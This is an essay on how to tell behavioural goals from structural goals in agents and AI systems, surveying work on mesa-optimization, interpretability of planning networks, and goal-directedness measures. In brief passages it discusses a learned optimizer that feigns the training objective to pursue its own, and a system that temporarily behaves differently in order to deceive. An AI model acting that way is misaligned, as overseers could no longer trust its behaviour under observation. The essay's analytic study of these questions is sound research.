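If the third AGI never appears, a paperclip maximizer with the safeguard behaves exactly like one without it. Both join the alliance and make paperclips and thumbtacks, and neither has to decide whether to surrender. One could say that they have the same goals because they do the same things, or that their goals differ because only one of them has a component that checks every change against its original function.

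A *behavioural goal* is a goal that someone attributes to an agent because it describes or predicts what the agent does. A *structural goal*, which some sources call "mechanistic", is a part of the agent's mechanism that causes its choices. Playing chess well was a behavioural goal of Ruth's if her friends could predict her early nights before tournaments by assuming she wanted to play well. It was a structural goal if something in her brain represented playing well and helped cause those early nights.

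### A planner and a table that act alike

Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor of ten squares by ten, any of which may be blocked, and always takes a shortest route to a loading bay in one corner. It contains a map, a note of which square the bay is on, and a program that compares routes. A second robot contains only a table listing the first robot's move for every arrangement of blocked squares and every position. The two robots move identically on every floor, so the goal of reaching the bay predicts both equally well. An engineer can send the first robot to a different corner by changing the note, but to send the second there, the engineer has to rewrite much of a table with more than 10³¹ entries.

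The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". It stores every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, and replies with the next line of one that begins the same way as the current conversation. Block concluded that the machine would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Nobody could build the machine, but he thought his argument required only that it be possible in principle.

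An agent can also have a structural goal that does not show in its behaviour. If the first robot's wheels jam, it may go on comparing routes to the bay while standing still. Someone watching would best predict its movements by ignoring the bay.

### Separable goals

Mark Xu's post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the distinction with an analogy to automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, the present state and the next symbol lead to one new state. A nondeterministic automaton may allow several, and it accepts the string if any possible path ends in acceptance. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which may be far larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states to accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol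 from the end is 1, while a deterministic one needs 1,024.

So we cannot tell which kind a machine is from the strings it accepts. Xu calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that describing it that way is simpler, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is behaviourally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. Similarly, a few words about the loading bay describe what the robot with the table does, but its mechanism is a very long list of moves.

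By Xu's criterion, an agent is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The goal should be a fairly compact part of the mechanism, and the process should be able to achieve it in many environments. This is nearly the goal-plus-optimizer model, but Xu does not require the goal to stay fixed, so an agent that replaced its goal every morning could meet the criterion. Xu also leaves far-sightedness out of the criterion, because a far-sighted agent and a short-sighted one may differ in only one number, like the γ in Legg and Hutter's first score.

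Xu conjectures that an agent with a behavioural goal will usually have a structural one too, assuming, among other things, that the goal is complicated enough and the environment varied enough. The conjecture's two main parts are that an agent that tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimization, and that an agent whose apparent goal falls within a narrow range of likely goals will contain an explicit representation of that goal.

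The size of the table gives some support to the first part. No real robot could store 10³¹ moves, so a robot that copes with any floor has to work out its moves somehow. But it might get by with heuristics, such as heading for the corner and following the wall whenever something is in the way. Xu asks how much optimization such heuristics can contain, and whether simple goals are more likely to be explicitly represented or are just easier to approximate with heuristics. If they are just easier to approximate, an agent that appears to have a very simple goal is poor evidence of a structural one.

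### The case for defining goals by behaviour

Adam Shimi, whose literature review Xu builds on, replied that a maze-solver using heuristics and one using systematic search will behave the same in the mazes somebody has tested but differently in others. He thinks that if they behaved the same in every possible maze, the difference between their mechanisms would not matter.

His view owes a lot to Dennett's *intentional stance*. Taking this stance towards something means predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way really has beliefs and desires. The lectern does not qualify, because the stance adds nothing to what anyone could already predict about it.

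*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies such theories to language agents, which combine a language model with a memory written in ordinary sentences. One agent in an earlier experiment began with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A theorist who looks for desires in the mechanism can point to the sentence stating that goal. An interpretationist, who holds that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that makes sense in light of them, will ask whether the agent talks and acts like someone planning a party. If it never invited anyone, the two theorists could disagree about whether it wanted the party. Someone could replace the sentence without changing the language model, so this agent comes close to having a separable goal, although nothing keeps that goal fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations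 and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Shimi at first defended a purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness. People ask whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed because they want to know how safe and competitive it will be. Both properties depend only on what a system does, so he argued that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two systems that always acted alike, and were therefore equally safe, could differ in goal-directedness, which would make it a poor predictor of safety. He defined behaviour as everything a system would do in every possible environment. Nobody can observe all of that, so he agreed that in practice researchers have to study a system's structure, but only to work out how it will behave.

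One commenter answered with the example of anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around. It is still a useful predictor even though an angry man may be so tired that he goes to bed instead of starting a fight, which makes him as safe as a calm man. Anger also has aspects that are hard to describe as behaviour, such as imagining a punch, and people can pretend to be angry. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed. He still held that two systems that behave the same way in all situations are equally goal-directed, because a man who pretended so well that he always acted as an angry man would is just as likely to punch someone.

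Another commenter pointed out that a property can help to predict behaviour by causing it. Whether a ship sinks may depend only on how much water gets in, but a hole in the hull is not a fact about the water. Goals may likewise cause the behaviour that makes a system dangerous without consisting in that behaviour. I think this is the weakest point of Shimi's argument. The objection leaves the structural definition open but doesn't prove it right.

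The commenter who raised the example of anger also doubted that anyone will ever meet two generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour and very different mechanisms, and thought we should not base our use of the concept on such an unlikely pair. A more realistic pair comes from AlphaGo, a program that plays the game Go. The full program searches through many continuations, while its value network, which evaluates positions, plays very well without any search. It would be hard to tell from their moves that they work differently, but knowing that they do helps to predict how they will play in positions where nobody has seen them play.

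Shimi later restated his view in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he calls his earlier ideas confused. He denies that he is a behaviourist, since the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to a system. He accepts that checking for goal-directedness probably requires knowledge of a system's structure, and he gives more weight to what the system could have learned from its training. But he still thinks that people worry about goal-directed systems because of the kinds of things they might do, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out mechanisms that lead to those kinds of behaviour. When a commenter asked about a system that temporarily behaves differently in order to deceive, Shimi replied that it must eventually pursue its goal if it is to achieve it. His definition can therefore still cover such a system, but this is little help to someone who has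 to decide whether to trust the system before then.

### What an agent would do if its actions had different effects

One can learn more about an agent's goals, without examining its internals, by changing the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

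In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. A mouse that goes right may want cheese, or may just have a habit of going right. Now suppose someone makes the cheese 90% likely to be on the left and lets the mouse find this out over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that it slips 75% of the time, because heading away from the cheese then gives it the better chance.

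Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. An experimenter changes how one part of the situation works, gives the system a chance to adapt, and records what else changes. From the results, the algorithm infers which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve. The mouse needs a chance to find out about each change because even a mouse that wants cheese will go the wrong way if someone moves the cheese without its knowledge.

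A rock that is the right size to block a pipe does not count as an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. An ordinary thermostat would not adapt either if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. But a designer who knew about the alteration would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same usually applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy no longer changes after training and only the training process would have adapted.

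The test does not reliably detect structural goals. Suppose somebody crosses the wires in the two delivery robots, so that the command to go left moves them right. The planner will fail as badly as the robot with the table unless it can learn what its commands now do. But an even larger table could list the right moves given where the robot's first few moves took it. A robot with that table would adapt, although it contains neither a goal nor a search for routes. The test is still behavioural, but it covers much more behaviour than anyone would see if the effects of the agent's actions never changed.

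An observer can infer a good deal of what an agent knows about the world from how it adapts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows how to recover a model of causes and effects from an agent's policy in altered conditions. For example, an observer who cannot see which diseases patients have may still work out how common each disease is, and how one affects another, from how a doctor's treatments change between populations. The reconstruction is exact if the doctor always adapts optimally, and approximate otherwise. This result resembles Xu's conjecture but concerns beliefs rather than goals. It also shows only that the policy as a whole contains the information, and a large enough lookup table would contain it too.

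### Objectives that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* structurally, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything, although the person who designed it was one.

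Training a neural network is also a search, which adjusts the network's weights to improve its score on a *base objective*. The resulting network may itself be an optimizer with its own objective, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. They distinguish this from the *behavioural objective*, which the system's behaviour appears to optimize. More precisely, the behavioural objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring rewards from behaviour, would find. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which may just be 1 if the cap does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. The function of 1s and 0s that fits Ruth is the same kind of function, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is neither interesting nor useful to know that a system optimizes it.

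Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may go to a door or skilfully navigate to a red object. Someone who has watched only the training cannot know which objective the agent has. Testing it in the new maze or inspecting the network might reveal the objective, but a test can mislead. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a mesa-optimizer that understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to its own objective.

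They use evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, so spreading genes is roughly the base objective. Yet few people care how common their genes are, and many decide not to have children. A defender of the redescription objection might say that Ruth's fixed higher goal was always to spread her genes, but this would confuse the process that shaped her brain with what her brain pursues.

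A mesa-optimizer by definition has a clear objective, but real minds may be less tidy. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *clean* goal-directedness from *messy* goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed mind has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its knowledge and its ability to reason about means. One could change the goal in the slot without changing the engine. In a messily goal-directed mind, what looks like a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each arising in particular circumstances, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are abilities or beliefs. Carlsmith says the distinction is not fully clear to him and treats it as a matter of degree.

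Carlsmith places human beings somewhere between explicit reasoning and heuristics. People can reason about how to do an arbitrary, unfamiliar task, so they have something like a general engine. But a man who wanted no biscuits may take one without thinking when he walks past the tin. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts would fail in another market. So Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about goals, and the need for speed in a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics. If he is right, Xu's conjecture will hold best for agents that face many unfamiliar situations.

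In messy minds, changing the goal may change the abilities too. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion makes him gentle and distracts him. Ruth's patience may likewise be part of both her values and her skills. If so, we couldn't give her the goal of gambling for a living and expect her to pursue it as skilfully.

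### Looking for goals and plans inside networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but researchers have found plans inside some trained networks. Two teams studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The networks learned from reward alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game. Their internal activity is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square in each of three layers.

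Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another set predicted from which side the player would next step onto it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given only the board. Their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for its first five moves, the predictions grew more accurate over those moves, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve a plan.

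They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short way. The researchers altered its activity on the short route to represent "never go here", and at one square to direct it along the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. As a control, they made alterations of similar size using untrained, random probes.

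| Layer altered | Player takes long path | With random probes | Box takes long route | With random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are very strong for the player and weaker for the boxes, especially in the first layer. In every successful attempt the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the researchers had replaced the plan but not its purpose.

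Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a similar network plans. Its three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each holding one number for every square of the board. They classified 59 of these as path channels, in which high activity on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate at solving levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. They could also change the network's move by editing the path channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the channels for box movements, but in only 53.2% with those for the player, which matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

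The network builds a path from both ends. Some of its weights start short segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a segment runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop. When two segments conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this understanding to make the extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a level of forty squares by forty, although it had trained only on boards of ten by ten.

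Researchers can locate, read and rewrite this network's plans. It also has channels that mainly record where the targets are. But the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the weights that start paths at targets and stop them there, rather than stored in any channel. To make the network keep boxes off the targets, an engineer would probably have to change those weights, and so change the planning process itself. By Xu's criterion, this is good evidence of an optimization process but much weaker evidence of a separable goal.

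One likely reason is that the goal never changed during training. A network has to represent the targets' positions separately because they differ from level to level, but it doesn't need a separate representation of a goal that is always the same. If so, separable goals should be more common in systems that have to pursue different goals at different times, and a goal that stayed fixed throughout an agent's life would be the hardest to find.

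A language model receives a different task with each prompt, so its current goal has to be represented somewhere. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from having no walls to being a maze. They compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

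They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. A goal of reaching the square predicts most of what the model does, but not all of it. The rest looks like one of Carlsmith's local heuristics. The model might also have mistakenly treated the key as a means of reaching the square, since the prompt explained what keys and doors were for.

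Probes of the model's internal activity recovered a rough map showing approximately where the player and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in words, its activity held less of this spatial information and more about the next move. But a model may not use the information that a probe finds. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about information on future events in a story, which may help with the current prediction and have nothing to do with planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore counts an internal feature as part of a plan only if it causally affects the word that the model is supposed to be planning. The experiments that altered activity in the Sokoban networks meet a similar standard, so they are better evidence than a map that a probe can read.

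### Structural and behavioural meta-goals

Suppose two household robots take up one activity after another. The first records its learning progress and uses the record to choose activities, as some autotelic agents do. The second has a counter that starts at 100 for each new activity and drops by one with every attempt. At zero, the robot switches to an activity it has not tried. Most activities in the house take about a hundred attempts to learn, so both robots usually move on when they have nearly mastered an activity. An observer could predict both robots well by assuming that they aim to learn as much as possible.

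Learning is a structural meta-goal for the first robot because part of its mechanism measures improvement, and this measure causes each change of activity. If an engineer falsified the record to show rapid progress at opening drawers, the robot would go back to the drawers. Learning is only a behavioural meta-goal for the second robot, which has no such record. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using similar interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store information about a goal from systems that only appear to have one.

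The two robots would also behave differently from each other in a different house. If an activity took a thousand attempts to learn, the first robot would keep practising it as long as it was improving faster at it than at other activities, while the second would stop after a hundred. The second would press a light switch a hundred times, although it had nothing left to learn after two presses.

The second robot's counter presumably starts at 100 because its designer knew how many attempts it takes to learn things in that house. If it took 1,000 attempts, the designer would have started the counter at 1,000. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the robot adapts only when considered together with its designer. The goal of learning as much as possible explains why the robot is built as it is, but the robot does not pursue that goal.

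The paperclip maximizer with the safeguard also has a structural meta-goal, even if it never encounters a change that it would veto. Ruth's case is harder to judge. Something in her brain may have tracked how fast she was improving at chess and made her restless when she slowed down. Or interest in any pursuit may fade after some years, perhaps because people whose interests faded learned more useful things and left more descendants. In that case she would have tired of chess even if she had still been improving quickly, and learning would explain why human interests fade, but it would not have been one of her goals.

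## How to tell an informative goal attribution from an empty one

Nobody can look into Ruth's brain to see whether anything there tracked her progress at chess, so anyone who claims that she always wanted to keep learning has to defend the claim mainly by what it predicts. The claim is informative to the extent that her behaviour could have shown it to be wrong.

### Twenty choices and a siren

Suppose a robot at a small waterworks opens one of two valves every hour for twenty hours, valve A to draw water from the river or valve B to draw it from a reservoir. A siren may sound once, just before one of the choices, or not at all. The robot has 20 decision points before it hears the siren. If the siren sounds before the first choice, 20 decision points follow it. If it sounds before the second, 19 follow, and so on down to one, which makes 210 in all. The robot's policy therefore has 230 entries,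 and a utility function built from the policy needs all of them.

Suppose an observer watches a single run in which the siren sounds before the eighth choice, and the robot opens valve A seven times and then valve B thirteen times. This fixes 20 entries of the robot's policy and leaves the other 210 open. More than 10⁶³ policies share those 20 entries, and the history-based construction supplies a utility function for each of them. So even after the run, the construction gives the observer no reason to expect one valve rather than the other at any point the robot has not reached.

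The short rule "A before the siren, B after" also fits the run, and it predicts all 210 remaining entries. But "A for seven hours, then B" fits equally well. In a second run, the siren sounds before the fifteenth choice, which takes the robot to 13 new decision points, and the two rules disagree about seven of them. If the robot does what the siren rule predicts at all 13, the rule has passed a test that choices made by coin toss would pass only about once in 8,192 attempts.

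A short rule that fits the robot's behavior deserves more trust than a long one because there are fewer short rules. Suppose that before the first run the observer had decided to consider only rules that take at most ten yes-or-no symbols to write in a fixed code. There are 2,046 such rules, and 1,048,576 ways of opening the valves over twenty hours. If the robot had been tossing a coin, the chance that any of the rules would fit the run was about 1 in 500. There are enough rules of twenty symbols to fit every possible run, so a fit with one of them might mean nothing. The observer also has to choose the code in advance, because otherwise anyone can invent a code in which a single symbol stands for exactly what the robot did.

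A rule can also predict well for the wrong reason. If a factory upstream discharges its waste at night, the siren will usually sound soon after dark, and the robot may be responding to the darkness rather than the siren. The observer can test this by sounding the siren at noon.

### From a rule to a goal

Even if the siren rule passes all these tests, it is, like any fixed rule, not yet a goal. An engineer could make a robot follow it by wiring a microphone to a relay. Attributing a goal to the robot would also let us predict what it does when its usual means fail. The table compares three robots that agree at all 230 decision points.

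| Situation | Robot with a relay | Robot that wants river water, then reservoir water | Robot that wants the town to have clean water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve B jams after the siren | Keeps turning valve B | Looks for another way to draw from the reservoir | Looks for any clean source |
| The reservoir is foul as well | Opens valve B | Opens valve B | Looks for a third source |
| The siren breaks before it has sounded | Opens valve A | Opens valve A | Repairs the siren |

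The robot's response to the jammed valve shows whether it has a goal after the siren, but not whether it had the same goal before, since a robot that had just acquired a desire for reservoir water would also look for another way to get it. The response to the broken siren is better evidence of a higher goal because only the third robot has a reason to repair the siren, much as only some of the four agents facing a change of project had a reason to prepare for either outcome.

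A defender of the redescription objection therefore has to do more than find a higher goal that covers both halves of Ruth's life. The higher goal is informative if it predicts something that the simplest rival, a list of her goals and when they changed, does not.

### Goals against lists of reactions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if it is best described by how it reacts to what it observes, and an *agent* if it is best described by a goal it pursues. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while a goal of reaching the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network picks moves by reacting to positions, without searching ahead.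 Describing those reactions would take an enormous number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons is better described as a device or as an agent. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on which of six things is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible tables of reactions. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route and makes a mistake with some fixed probability. To compare the two, they calculated how probable each description made the triangle's actual moves, averaging over all the tables for the device and over all the goals and mistake rates for the agent. The scores below are negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower score is better, and a difference of 7 means that one description made the moves about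 a thousand times as probable as the other did.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A simple reaction predicts the moves of the triangle in the second row far better than any of the four goals. An observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the researchers did not include that goal, so the result depends partly on which goals they allowed. Limiting the candidate goals keeps the attribution from being empty, but it can also exclude the right goal.

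In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. Described as an agent with one goal, it scored 92.1, worse than the 64.5 it scored as a device. Described as an agent that could change its goal, with a probability that fell as the run went on, it scored 30.3. That description makes the moves about 10¹⁴ times as probable as the device description does. So an agent can change its goals and still be best described by them, as long as it does not change them too often.

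This is good evidence that an observer of goal revision need not choose between a fixed goal and no goal at all. It does not rule out a higher goal, because the candidates included no goal that would make it worth turning from magenta to green. Such a goal would have to score lower than "first magenta, then green", which is already short, and a higher goal that simply contains those words would not lower the score.

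Whether something counts as an agent or a device also depends on how one measures the length of a description. In a sufficiently general programming language, someone can describe any agent as a device by writing a program that works out the best route and reports the first step. The device description is then longer than the agent description only by the length of the route-finding program, no matter how long the behavior continues. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time, so that a device that has to plan receives a larger penalty. Because they do not penalize agents for planning, they worry that everything will then look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on long goals to compensate. They call their definition relative partly because it depends on what the observer already knows and can compute.

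### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure by how much a goal improves an observer's predictions over pure guessing. They start from a utility function and construct the policies that an agent with that function might follow at every level of competence. For a single choice, these have the form

probability of an action ∝ exp(β · expected utility of the action)

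where β says how reliably the agent chooses what is best for it. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The observer uses whichever β predicts the agent best.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With β equal to the natural logarithm of 2, the two actions have weights of 2 and ½, which gives exactly 80%. Guessing would give each direction a probability of ½. The mouse's score is

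0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

while a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system with respect to something it cannot affect.

The score easily excludes one kind of empty attribution. A utility function that gives every history the same number scores 0, because it makes every action equally good and so predicts no better than guessing. The function of 1s and 0s built from an agent's own policy is harder to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if any utility function over an agent's own actions is allowed, every policy that leaves nothing to chance gets the highest possible score. The waterworks robot would score 13.9 for its twenty choices whichever valves it opened. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other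 things, such as the states of the world that the actions lead to. If the goal has to concern the water in the town's pipes, the robot scores well only if its choices affect the water and the observer can predict them from that effect. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

They also found that goals that are easy to achieve get lower scores. In a small grid with a cliff and a wind, they computed the best policy for reaching a target region, then enlarged the region. Measured against the actual reward, the policy's score fell from 37.8 for a target of one square to 16.8 for three squares, and was 18.9 for four. When they let an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest part of the region, and a goal of reaching just that part predicted its behavior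 better. This is a problem for the redescription objection when the higher goal is vague. Many different lives would achieve the goal "to master something difficult", so Ruth's years of chess are weaker evidence for it than for a goal of playing chess well. The vaguer goal can make up the difference only by also predicting her years at the piano.

One of their theorems further complicates the search for a higher goal. If an agent affects some outcome only through certain intermediate events, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards those events as towards the outcome. Suppose Ruth's studying can affect her father's approval only through how well she plays chess. An observer of her studying will then find playing well at least as good an explanation as his approval. To learn which she wants for its own sake, someone would have to break the connection, for example by having her father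 turn against chess.

The measure from MacDermott and colleagues covers only the situations that an agent's own policy leads to, and they leave the use of interventions to future work. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal, and that the agent may still have one.

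A low score may also mean that the agent is incompetent or misinformed. In 2025, Tom Everitt and others proposed first estimating what a language model can do, then asking how much of that ability it uses on a task. Arghal and colleagues had a model navigate grids drawn in text and used probes to recover a map of each grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best ones according to that map, and about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the recovered one. Many of its errors therefore look like a sensible pursuit of the goal by an agent that had misread the grid. This explanation would be empty if the researchers could attribute any beliefs they liked to the model, but they took the beliefs from its internal activity. The fit improved when they allowed up to ten candidate positions for the player and the goal, but a looser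 map also rules out fewer moves. Altering the activity of a single layer did not change what the model did, so they could not show that the recovered map caused its moves.

### Why a simple description is not enough

All these measures assume that agents mostly choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and irrationality. Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. In Ruth's case, an observer who knew everything she would ever do could still choose among these descriptions:

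| What Ruth wants at thirty | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To make music | Fairly well, with ordinary human lapses |
| To avoid making music | Always picks what serves her wishes worst |
| Nothing | Acts as she does whatever she wants |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | Picks whatever she wants most at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for short descriptions does not exclude the last three, contrived as they seem. Given the shortest description of Ruth's wants and planner that fits her, a small program can run the planner on the wants to produce her policy, and a few more lines can turn the policy into the third or fourth description. Those two are therefore about as short as any description of her can be. The second description is the first with both signs reversed, which takes about one more line. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the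 score they use has the same limitation, since a mouse that flees the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

There is an argument, but no proof, that the sensible description is longer than the contrived ones. The argument is that a complete sensible description has to record every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one in which the extra lines really are few.

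More observation would not help, because the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows the whole policy. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and how well they pursue it, and that these don't come from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions* and propose that designers build some into any machine that has to learn human preferences.

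Behaviour and simplicity alone cannot settle the dispute about Ruth. A defender cannot use them to show that she had one higher goal all along, nor can a critic use them to show that her goals changed, since someone could say that she still wants only chess and became a hopeless planner at twenty-four. Almost nobody would believe this, because we assume that a competent adult who practises the piano for four hours a day does not spend every minute of it wishing she were doing something else. That assumption is reasonable, and both sides can use it.

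### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard direct their doubts about objective measurement mainly at MacDermott and colleagues' measure. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese on a grid that contains none, where wandering at random is as good a policy as any, and a mouse beside a black hole, which ends up in the hole whatever it does. In both cases, they argue, pursuing the goal looks the same as behaving randomly. They are right, but this does not support their suggestion that the measure is too permissive, since every policy of the first mouse scores zero. That mouse may still want cheese, but its behavior on this grid is poor evidence of whether it does.

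Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, food, or relief from hunger, and may want it now or by tomorrow. Researchers can distinguish some of these by swapping the cheese for bread, but there is always a finer distinction that they have not tested. A mind that revises its goals raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Whether Ruth changed her goal at twenty-four depends on how finely we describe it, because a coarse enough description covers every goal she has had.

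They also argue that the calculations become unworkable when agents respond to one another. If each of two mice chooses its direction by guessing what the other will do, an observer has to model each mouse's model of the other, and the work grows very quickly. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the agent. A mouse with no idea of cheese may be searching for something yellow, and count as looking for cheese only because the yellow things on its grid are cheese.

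Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent does not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the tasks were to sort points into two groups, and a network that does this does not obviously have a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also did not examine the networks' activity, which is where other researchers found plans in networks playing Sokoban.

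They allow that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions, which is enough for most purposes here. An observer chooses which goals to compare and under which conditions, but not which goal predicts better. For example, whether the waterworks robot repairs its siren does not depend on who the observer is.

### Stable tastes and consumption capital

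Economists have argued for decades about a theory that treats tastes the way the redescription objection treats goals. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in what people must give up to get the things they value. On their account, people combine goods such as concert tickets with time and skill to produce what they ultimately value, such as music appreciation. An hour of listening produces more appreciation for someone who has already listened a great deal, and Stigler and Becker call the accumulated effect of past experience *consumption capital*. So on this theory, someone listens to more and more music because past listening has made appreciation easier to produce, while their taste for it has stayed the same.

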